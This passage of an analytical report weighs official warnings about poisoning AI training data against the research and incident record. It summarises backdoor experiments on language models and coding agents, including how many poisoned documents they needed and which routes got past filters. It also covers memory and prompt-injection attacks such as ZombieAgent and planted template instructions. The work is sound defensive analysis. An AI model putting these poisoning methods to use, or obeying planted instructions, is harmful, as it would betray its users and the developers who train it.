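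That argument doesn't extend to expensive controls. Hashing is cheap, but it only catches changes made after publication. Catching poisoned data at the source takes human review, repeated rankings or several separately trained models, all of which are expensive. The Australian-led agencies acknowledged this in 2026, when they added that training several models "may not be practical for lower-risk situations", but they didn't say which situations are lower-risk.

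This is where equal warnings become a problem. Besides their ten general practices, the NSA and its partners list more than 30 mitigations and don't say which to adopt first. Suppose a company has $30,000 left in its security budget and two options, with invented figures:

| Option | Chance of the incident per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss avoided if the control halves the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
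| Have people recheck fine-tuning data for poison | 1% | $5 million | $25,000 a year |
| Restrict what an email assistant can do | 20% | $1 million | $100,000 a year |

The company should clearly choose the second option. The first would be better for a large model developer that stood to lose $500 million from a poisoning attack, because it would avoid $2.5 million a year in expected losses. The agencies can't estimate the losses for every reader, which is a good reason not to publish one ranking for everyone, but they could help readers estimate the chances.

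Intelligence agencies and national incident response teams learn about attacks that victims never make public. They could say roughly how many confirmed cases of poisoned training data in language models they have investigated, if any, without naming a victim or revealing a method. Even "none so far" would be useful, although it would not rule out attacks that nobody had noticed. An unsupported claim that attackers are "already poisoning" training data is much less helpful.

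The table compares the main documents by date. "Evidence cited" means the evidence each document gives for how it treats poisoning or for the priority shown.

| Document | Date | Treatment of poisoning | Priority given | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC post by Martin R | August 2023 | One of two weaknesses of language models that it discusses | None stated; reports far more examples of prompt injection | Research by Carlini and colleagues |
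| Guidelines for secure AI system development (Australian Cyber Security Centre) | November 2023 | Named beside prompt injection; covers user feedback | None between attacks | None where it names poisoning |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (Australian Signals Directorate) | January 2024 | First threat described | None; the order has no stated meaning | Tay |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Passed 2024 | Providers of high-risk systems must address it where appropriate | None between attacks | None in the article |
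| UK code and ETSI TS 104 223 | January and April 2025 | Threat modelling, plus records of public training data | None between attacks | None; argues that discovery will probably come after training |
| Press release by ANSSI | February 2025 | One of three kinds of AI-specific attack | Classic cyberattacks are more credible | Argument from weaknesses shared with other software |
| *AI Data Security* (NSA) | May 2025 | Explains attacks on web data and recommends controls | Web-crawled data is riskier than curated data | Mainly the paper by Carlini and colleagues |
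| AI supply-chain guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | October 2025, revised March 2026 | One of several data risks | Left to each organisation | The May 2025 publication and an unnamed survey |
| NCSC post by David C | December 2025 | Not discussed | Warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable | How language models process text; OWASP's ranking |

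## The experiments behind the warnings

Researchers have repeatedly shown that poisoned data can change how a language model behaves, but most experiments test only one or two of the steps in a real attack and assume the others succeed. A real attacker would have to get the poison into a training set, get it past the developer's filters, and make the model learn it well enough that later training doesn't undo it. The models are also small. The largest one poisoned during pre-training in these studies has 13 billion weights, whereas the estimate of data needs in NIST's taxonomy is for a model with 520 billion.

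### Getting poison into web data

Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets vulnerable to split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired domain name that the dataset still lists. The $60 that the NSA and its partners quote would have given an attacker control of about 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. Developers use such datasets for models that handle images, so the price is only a rough guide to the cost of poisoning text.

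Carlini and colleagues ran their experiments without poisoning any public dataset. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error to every visitor, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of the targeted image 60% of the time.

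The researchers then told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks. They supplied patches that let the most popular download tool check hashes, and warned Wikipedia that attackers could time edits to its snapshots. They looked for signs of a real split-view attack in two of the datasets and found none. But the fix hasn't become standard. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared came without hashes, and nearly all third-party tools for downloading two older datasets ignored the hashes that existed.

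In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. They examined a much broader route for poisoning, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, put short poisoned comments into saved copies, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's filters.

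| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 186,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. They may be understating the difficulty, because they posted nothing on real sites and so didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. They also tested only one developer's filters.

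They also tested putting poison in automatically placed advertisements, but the poison doesn't reach the dataset because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement's text loads.

### Why a constant number matters

The target of 250 pages comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

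The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Attacking the largest models didn't take more poisoned documents than attacking the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Until then, researchers had usually described an attacker's budget as a percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for instance, gave the attacker 0.1% in most of their experiments. The difference between a percentage and a fixed number grows with the dataset. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following comparison:

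| Training data | Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens (NIST's example; not tested) | 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

Collecting more training text would protect developers if an attack had to poison a fixed percentage of it, but not if the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. In that case, more text may even help the attacker, because collecting from more websites gives outsiders more places to plant poisoned documents.

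A fixed number also makes inspection harder. Suppose the 260 billion tokens are split into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Reviewers who read a million at random would find, on average, about one of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic filters can read everything, but they would have to be extremely good. If a filter caught 99% of the poison, the attacker could make up for it by planting 25,000 documents, which is a large but not absurd number. Under the 0.1% rule, the attacker would have to plant more than 15 million to get past the same filter.

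Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution from extra clean text. But dilution seems weak anyway. When Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on half or double the usual amount of text, the attack worked about equally well.

The finding's main weakness is that models easily learn to produce gibberish, which is of limited use to an attacker. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The last row of the table is valid only if the pattern holds for a dataset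 40 times larger than any they used.

A target of 250 web comments may also be too low because comments are short. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so matching the volume of text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would take about 8,400 surviving comments. The number of documents may matter more than their length, but neither experiment settles this. Some developers also use another model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. It removed the signal from gibberish attacks, so it would probably stop the type of attack with the best evidence for a low threshold.

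### More useful attacks on pre-training

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks on models with between 600 million and 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then gave it ordinary chatbot training with clean examples and preferences. After that training, three attacks still had a measurable effect. They made models produce gibberish, repeat the private text in a prompt, or favour one product or false fact over another. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, did not persist through the chatbot training, although earlier research had found that backdoors fine-tuned into a model could persist through safety training.

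Making a model produce gibberish may be useful to an attacker. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to stop chatbots from using them. The attack that failed is the most relevant to alignment because it was the only one aimed at the model's refusals.

False medical claims need no trigger and could affect any patient who asks about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted such claims in a copy of The Pile, a public training dataset of about 800 gigabytes. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That share of The Pile is about 8 megabytes of text. Names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in the dataset, so there would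 presumably be fewer accurate passages to counter false claims about them.

*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the study, calls for checks that go beyond conventional benchmarks. Alber and colleagues propose one that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. This could catch false claims whether they came from poisoning or honest mistakes. Their experiment started with the false text already in the dataset, so the 0.001% figure measures the model's sensitivity to that text, not how easily someone could plant it.

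*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for companies that use AI agents. The researchers tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program when its input contained a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained them further on only clean example answers, preferences and automatically checked tasks. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

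When the trigger was the ordinary path, the largest finished agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts at the largest size. In a check on ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command and performed about as well as clean ones.

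Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. The success rate can reach 92.7% even if a single attempt works only 8% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is reasonable for this kind of attack.

They also tried much less poison, using the rare string and one training run at each level. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 short documents, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. So an amount of poison that reliably made a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish had only a faint effect when the goal was to make an agent take a specific action after further training. It would be a mistake to treat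 250 documents as enough for every backdoor.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. They taught models to prefer one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training tokens. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the preference for the chosen brand by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million weights) and their largest (1.3 billion). After fine-tuning on clean examples, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a fixed command, but neither trend can be safely extrapolated to a model a hundred times larger.

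### Poisoned example answers

Attacks on alignment data need fewer examples in absolute terms, because the datasets are smaller, but usually a larger share of them.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models with between 770 million and 11 billion weights to follow written instructions. In their best-known test, they added 100 poisoned examples to make the models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. A 3-billion-weight model then misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him, including on tasks the researchers hadn't poisoned. When every poisoned example had a correct label, the rate was still 55.6%, and a person checking those examples would find no wrong labels.

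The 100 poisoned examples were a larger dose than they sound, because the researchers trained on ten tasks with only about 500 examples each. The poison made up roughly 2% of the data, and the models went through it ten times. The access was realistic for its time, since some public instruction datasets accepted contributions from anyone. Wan and colleagues also found a partial defence, which was to remove the 6.3% of examples that the model found hardest to predict. This removed half the poison and cut the error rate to 35.2%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. It worked much less well if the model used to find those examples had already trained on the data for too long.

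Souly and colleagues later tested whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They acknowledge that it is less clear how an attacker would get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data than into web data, though infiltrating a contractor is one possibility.

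### Poisoned preferences

Preference data was harder to exploit in the early experiments. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used a public Anthropic dataset and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With 0.5% of the pairs (212) poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present.

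The finished language model was much more robust. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the pairs before the model reliably learned the backdoor, which Rando and Tramèr call "likely impractical". One reason may be that the attacker can't write the model's answers at this stage and can only influence their scores. Another may be that honest annotators often disagree, so the method already has to tolerate wrong labels.

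This result applies quite directly to the "larkspur" example, in which an annotator plants 250 pairs among 50,000, also 0.5%, to make a model write phishing emails. In Rando and Tramèr's setup, that share would probably have corrupted the reward model without producing a usable backdoor in the chatbot. An attack on a single topic did succeed with 3%, but that would mean 1,500 pairs in the "larkspur" example.

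Other early studies reported needing less poisoned data for different goals. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on emotional triggers, summarises previous attacks on preference data as working with 1–5% poison. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes one of these attacks, RankPoison, which made a model write unusually long answers after a trigger word. This is a much milder result than removing a model's refusals.

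The training method matters a great deal. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with the older method on models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. They also examined what happens when an attacker has access to both the example answers and the preferences.

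Poisoning only the example answers created a strong backdoor at first, but clean preference training reduced its success to nearly zero. With DPO, poisoning only the preferences, at a rate of 2%, gave the attacker complete success on the smallest model. Adding a little poison to both stages worked better than poisoning either one alone. With the older preference-training method, the larger models learned the backdoor only when both stages were poisoned, and the smallest model never learned it.

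Sanderson and colleagues present the combined DPO attack as a fixed 1.5% budget split between the stages, but the two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The first is a share of 4,500 examples of refusals, and the second is a share of roughly 42,500 preference pairs, judging by Rando and Tramèr's counts for the same dataset. In actual examples:

| Attack | Poisoned example answers | Poisoned preference pairs | Result |
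|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, preferences only (Rando and Tramèr) | Not needed | 5%, about 2,100 | Backdoor emerges |
| DPO, preferences only (Sanderson and colleagues) | None | 2%, about 850 | 100% success |
| DPO, both stages (Sanderson and colleagues) | 0.5% of refusals, about 23 | 1%, about 425 | 100% success |
| DPO, both stages, other split (Sanderson and colleagues) | 2% of refusals, about 90 | 0.5%, about 210 | 60.8% success |

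About 23 poisoned answers therefore halved the number of preference pairs needed for complete success. The last row has the same share of poisoned preferences as "larkspur". An annotator with 250 pairs might get a working backdoor after all if the developer used DPO and an accomplice had planted example answers with the same trigger.

Some attacks on DPO work less well. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude to AI. The two trained models ranked the attacker's answer higher on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but only a limited share of their new answers expressed that attitude. The paper suggests that DPO can teach a model which of two answers is better without making it likely to write the better one. I suspect that the target behaviour also matters. A model can usually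 comply with a harmful request if something stops it from refusing, but it may almost never write an unprompted complaint about AI.

Applying the 250-document result to human feedback would be a guess, because it is still unclear whether poisoning preference data takes a fixed number of pairs or a fixed share. Rando and Tramèr found some evidence that the share matters more: showing the model data with 3% poison twice worked less well than showing it data with 5% poison once. Sanderson and colleagues varied the share but didn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned pairs would still work in a much larger dataset.

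### Who could get that much access

If a vendor has 100 annotators who each rank 500 of the 50,000 pairs, one dishonest annotator controls 1% of the data. The 5% attack would take five such annotators, and the 2% attack two, if they poisoned every pair they submitted. A reviewer who read all of one such annotator's work would see the same odd phrase in every prompt. The attack is easier to hide if the developer checks only random pairs from the whole dataset, or trains on ratings from users who can open many accounts.

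Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks for hostile labels, that the annotator writes the prompts, and that the developer reuses those prompts in the reinforcement learning step. They used data from a project that Anthropic described in 2022. All three assumptions were true of that project, but they may not be true of a leading developer today. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on alignment data are more powerful than attacks on web data but less practical, because companies often check and curate alignment data heavily.

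Example answers are probably easier for outsiders to tamper with, since developers sometimes take them from public collections of conversations. But in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, poison in the example answers disappeared after clean preference training. An outsider who can tamper only with example answers may therefore achieve little, at least against a developer whose preference data is clean.

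Many developers train reasoning models with automatic checks instead of annotators' preferences. Sanderson and colleagues describe this kind of training as robust to preference poisoning because annotators supply no preferences at that step. The protection depends on who controls the checking program, and it doesn't remove poison from earlier stages. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a final round of training with rewards from automatic checks.

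### From a working attack to a likely one

These experiments justify warnings and inexpensive precautions. They show that small amounts of poison can work, that ordinary capability tests can miss it, and that developers can't rely on later training to remove it. But they can't show how likely an attack is, because the results would be the same whether someone seriously tried to poison a large developer's training data every year or once in 50 years.

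A risk assessor also can't simply multiply these results together, because they come from different setups. The figure for comments reaching a dataset comes from short, natural-looking text, the 250-document threshold from long documents that end in gibberish, and the agent backdoor from a dataset that was 0.1% poisoned. None of these studies follows one attack from a live website to a finished commercial model. Hu and colleagues come closest for the training steps, but they put the poison into the dataset themselves, and their largest model had 4 billion weights.

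The experiments could overstate the danger, because the simulated developers followed a fixed recipe and didn't investigate anything suspicious, as a real company might. They could also understate it, because the simulated attackers were often unsophisticated. A patient attacker could probably do better than Sanderson and colleagues, who made no effort to optimise their trigger phrase, or Rando and Tramèr, who had to work with prompts that other people had written and answers that other models had generated.

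Large AI companies could answer some of these questions. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta worked on several of these studies, but the experiments used research models or public datasets, not a leading company's complete training process. A company could run the kind of test MITRE recommends by planting a harmless backdoor in the training data for a small model, then using its real filters, annotation checks and training stages. It could publish how much of the poisoned data got through and whether the backdoor worked, without revealing how the filters work.

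## The incidents that the guidance cites or counts

None of the real cases that NIST, MITRE and OWASP cite shows an attacker changing what a modern language model learned. The closest reports from 2025 and 2026 don't either, though they include malware in popular model repositories, a malicious dataset that let an attacker into Hugging Face's servers, and campaigns to spread falsehoods that chatbots might pick up. Most of these are attacks other than training-data poisoning. Some people have openly tried to corrupt language models' training data, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

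### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites three real cases of poisoning, none of which involved a modern language model: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware samples on VirusTotal.

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting racist and abusive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, and Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Tay has become the standard example of data poisoning, but it isn't clear how much of the abuse it learned from its attackers.

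Some of Tay's offensive output was probably repetition. In a radio interview published by WCLK (2016), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz said that Microsoft had given Tay a "repeat after me" game, and that users got some of its most awful tweets by dictating them. According to Wikipedia, however, it isn't publicly known whether the game was built in or learned. Either way, a chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything from it, which is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning.

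Other tweets may have come from Tay's original training data. The machine-learning blog Smerity argued in 2016 that this data was "already poisonous" and that Tay had not learned many of its worst tweets after launch. If so, Microsoft had failed to clean the data, and the attackers only prompted Tay to produce what it had learned before launch.

Only the abuse that Tay learned from hostile conversations counts as poisoning. MITRE ATLAS describes Tay as "directly influenced by its conversations", which could cover both learning from users and repeating their words. Some poisoning probably occurred, but the public accounts don't show how much, which weakens the main case behind MITRE's "realized" grade.

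The Gmail evidence is better in one respect, because it comes from someone who helped defend the system. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Google's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were clearly trying to poison training data, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any attempt changed what the filter blocked.

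The Gmail case is the most similar of the older cases to an attack on alignment data. A user who marks an email as "not spam" supplies a label, much as a chatbot user does by rating an answer. An outsider with many accounts can submit dishonest labels to either system without breaking into it.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. A spammer with 500 accounts could create 100,000 false labels by reporting 200 emails from each. A limit of five reports per account would cut that to 2,500, and the spammer would need 20,000 accounts to reach 100,000 again. The limit makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, since Bursztein notes that black-market forums routinely sell accounts. It would also do less against a small attack, because someone planting 250 "larkspur" pairs, which teach a model to write phishing emails when it sees that word, would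 need only 50 accounts.

His other two recommendations are to compare each new model with the previous one and to test it on a fixed set of examples that it must classify correctly. Either check could reveal a general shift in a spam filter, but probably not a backdoor.

Bursztein uses "data poisoning" more broadly than most researchers do. He also applies it to 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores, though he doesn't report that a model trained on those ratings.

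The VirusTotal case began when researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to make many variants of one sample and had uploaded them within a short time. The variants had identical compile times, and many wouldn't run.

MITRE ATLAS goes further in its step-by-step account of the case than in its summary. It says that several security vendors started to classify the files as ransomware, even though most of the files didn't work, and that the files poisoned the dataset used by "the ML model(s)". But it names neither a vendor nor a model. A scanner could have flagged the files because they resembled known ransomware, without having trained on any of them. The uploader's motive is also unknown, and the only harm MITRE describes is the mislabelling.

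### Demonstrations reported as attacks

MITRE labels most of its case studies as exercises. People who cite them elsewhere often drop the label, so a demonstration can end up in a list of real attacks.

PoisonGPT was a 2023 exercise in which researchers at the company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the original name with one letter missing. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on the benchmark the researchers used, so someone running that test would not have noticed the change. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers told it about the exercise.

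PoisonGPT shows that someone could distribute a tampered model without obvious signs of damage, but it tested the supply chain and didn't involve training data.

The confusion about the exposed container registries comes from Trend Micro, the company that reported them. Container registries store packaged software. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 that anyone on the internet could reach, and about 70% of them also let outsiders upload files. The company counted 1,453 AI models in the registries.

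In its announcement, Trend Micro calls this a "real-world data poisoning attack" but also describes the case study (AML.CS0028) as based on a "real-world scenario". The second description fits the evidence much better. Even if an attacker had exploited the weakness, the obvious method would have been to replace a finished model, which doesn't require changing its training data.

ATLAS includes two incidents in which outsiders had access that might have allowed poisoning, but MITRE reports no poisoning in either. In one, a researcher who got into Clearview AI's systems found credentials for its cloud storage. MITRE notes that a bad actor with access to the training data could have made the facial-recognition model misidentify people. In the other, known as ShadowRay, attackers spent at least seven months exploiting exposed servers that ran AI workloads. Investigators found cryptocurrency miners,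 which show that some of the attackers wanted free computing power. They also found Hugging Face access tokens that could have let the attackers replace their victims' models.

In a more recent anonymous post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, the writer claims that a dataset with a backdoor stayed on the site for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. The writer says Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of a report in April 2026 but had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it. The writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on it.

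The story is unverified, and the dataset's removal makes it hard to check. It is an important case if true, because downloads reportedly peaked in January as people started new fine-tuning projects, and some of them may have trained models on the data. Hugging Face could settle part of the question by confirming whether it removed such a dataset and how many times it was downloaded.

Microsoft published a post on the same kind of attack in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) used after pre-training can make coding agents run malicious code. Microsoft files the post under research, and the summary describes what such attacks can do without naming a victim. The post gives developers good reason to inspect outside datasets, but the summary alone doesn't justify adding another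 incident to the count.

### Malware in models and datasets

Most of the well-documented recent cases involve ordinary malware, such as the models in the JFrog research that OWASP cites. ReversingLabs, which also sells security software, found more malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2025. Loading one of these models opened a connection that let the attacker control the computer.

The attackers also evaded Hugging Face's scanner. They corrupted the files so that the malicious code ran before loading failed, but the scanner had to read a whole file to check it. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner. According to MITRE ATLAS, other malicious files in the same format may still escape detection.

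In May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending repository on Hugging Face. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security company's guide, mentions the discovery right after stating that the threat "is no longer theoretical". The discovery is evidence that attackers can get malware into a popular repository, but not that they can corrupt what a model learns, which is how the guide defines data poisoning.

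The incident most likely to be mistaken for training-data poisoning happened at Hugging Face two months later, because the attacker used a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a first-hand account. The attacker uploaded a dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company's servers automatically process uploaded datasets. One was in a loader that could run code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in the handling of a configuration file. Together they let the attacker run code on a Hugging Face machine.

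The attacker then gained wider control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion. The company's investigators analysed a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which language model the agents used.

Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. When it published the account on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

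The attack targeted the computer that processed the malicious dataset, and it didn't require a model to train on the data. A careless reader, or an automatic classifier like those OWASP used to sort its incident records, could still misfile the case as data poisoning because of the word "dataset".

The intrusion shows that an attacker who stole the right credentials from a company that hosts datasets might be able to poison training data that thousands of developers later download. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" is weaker than a confirmed match with a clean copy, but that doesn't justify counting the incident as poisoning.

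### Poisoned tools and memory

The word "poisoned" is now also used for attacks on AI agents. In September 2025, researchers found that someone had impersonated the email company Postmark and published a connector that let agents send email through Postmark's service. The first versions worked normally. After the connector passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor released an update that secretly copied every email to the impostor's address. MITRE calls the connector "poisoned" in its title for the case. The attack exposed users' private emails, but it didn't change any model and would have worked regardless of which model the agent used.

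Memory poisoning is closer to training-data poisoning because its effects last across conversations. ATLAS includes two demonstrations against ChatGPT. In the first, from 2024, a researcher hid instructions in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document, ChatGPT saved false facts to its memory and used them in later chats.

In the second, known as ZombieAgent, researchers at the security company Radware sent a malicious email to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with the inbox. Instructions hidden in the email told ChatGPT to remember sensitive information from future conversations and to follow further orders in a particular email, which the attacker could use to steal data repeatedly.

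Both attacks affected only one user's stored notes, whereas a poisoned model could behave badly for everyone who used it.

Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu demonstrated a backdoor that doesn't need training or memory. Some model files include a template that arranges a user's messages before the model processes them. The researchers altered the template to add hidden instructions whenever a trigger appeared. This worked on 18 models from seven families. To a user, it would look just like a backdoor learned from poisoned data. An investigator would have to inspect the template to tell the difference, and could easily report the wrong cause from the model's behaviour alone.

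### Falsehoods planted on the web

The strongest evidence that anyone is trying to corrupt the training data of modern language models comes from people who say they are doing it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit forum that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post false stories written as personal experiences and expect AI companies to collect them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make chatbots useless.

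In the group's best-known success, the AI search summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo once reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries normally draw on pages that the search engine has just found, so one planted post could have been enough, even if no model had learned the story. If that is what happened, it was retrieval poisoning.

It is also unclear whether chatbots pick up pro-Russian propaganda in training or through search. The Pravda network publishes a huge number of articles that few people read, and some researchers think they are mainly meant to be picked up by software that collects text for AI companies. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time, and that some cited its articles as sources. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the article through search,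 although the same text could also be in its training data.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the same model the same questions with web search turned off. If it still repeated a false claim that appeared only on the planted pages, it probably learned the claim in training. If a model's developers publish its training data, as Olmo 3's do, researchers could also search the data for the planted text.

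The activists might have enough people to do some damage. If one in 100 of the forum's followers wrote a single post, they would produce 460 posts, more than the 250 documents that produced a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But those documents all contained the same trigger and taught the same behaviour. A few hundred unrelated jokes wouldn't reinforce each other in that way, and a developer's filters might remove many of them.

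### The cases by type

The first table sorts the real cases, counting each campaign once. It leaves out the survey in which 26% of businesses said they had experienced AI data poisoning, because the published result doesn't describe individual attacks.

| Case | What the attacker altered | Attacker | Was a language model's training data involved? | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Conversations with a chatbot | 4chan users | Partly, but Tay predates modern language models | Abusive tweets; Microsoft withdrew Tay |
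| Gmail, 2017–18 | Users' spam reports | Spammer groups | No; a spam filter's | None stated |
| CNN app, 2017 | App-store ratings | 4chan users | No | An attempt to lower the app's ranking |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Malware samples | Unknown | No; possibly malware detectors' | Mislabelled files |
| JFrog's finds on Hugging Face | Model files | Unknown | No | Code that runs on the user's computer |
| ReversingLabs' finds on Hugging Face, 2025 | Model files | Unknown | No | Remote control of the user's computer |
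| Postmark connector, 2025 | A tool for AI agents | Unknown | No | Stolen emails |
| Pravda network, reported in 2025 | Web articles | Pro-Russian sites | Possibly; unproven | Chatbots repeated false claims |
| Top-trending Hugging Face repository, 2026 | A model repository | Not stated | No | Malware exposure |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | A dataset package | Unknown, using AI agents | No | Access to credentials and internal data |
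| r/poison, 2026 | Reddit posts | Activists | Possibly; unproven | A false search summary |

The second table covers demonstrations and the unverified claim.

| Case | What the researchers or testers altered | Was a language model's training data involved? |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | A model's weights | No |
| Exposed container registries | Nothing reported | No |
| Split-view attack on ten web datasets | Nothing in the public datasets | No; most effects tested on image models |
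| ChatGPT memory, 2024, and ZombieAgent, 2025 | Stored notes | No |
| Poisoned templates, 2025 | A template inside the model file | No |
| Anonymous Hugging Face dataset, 2026 | A public dataset, by the writer's account | Possibly; no affected model known |

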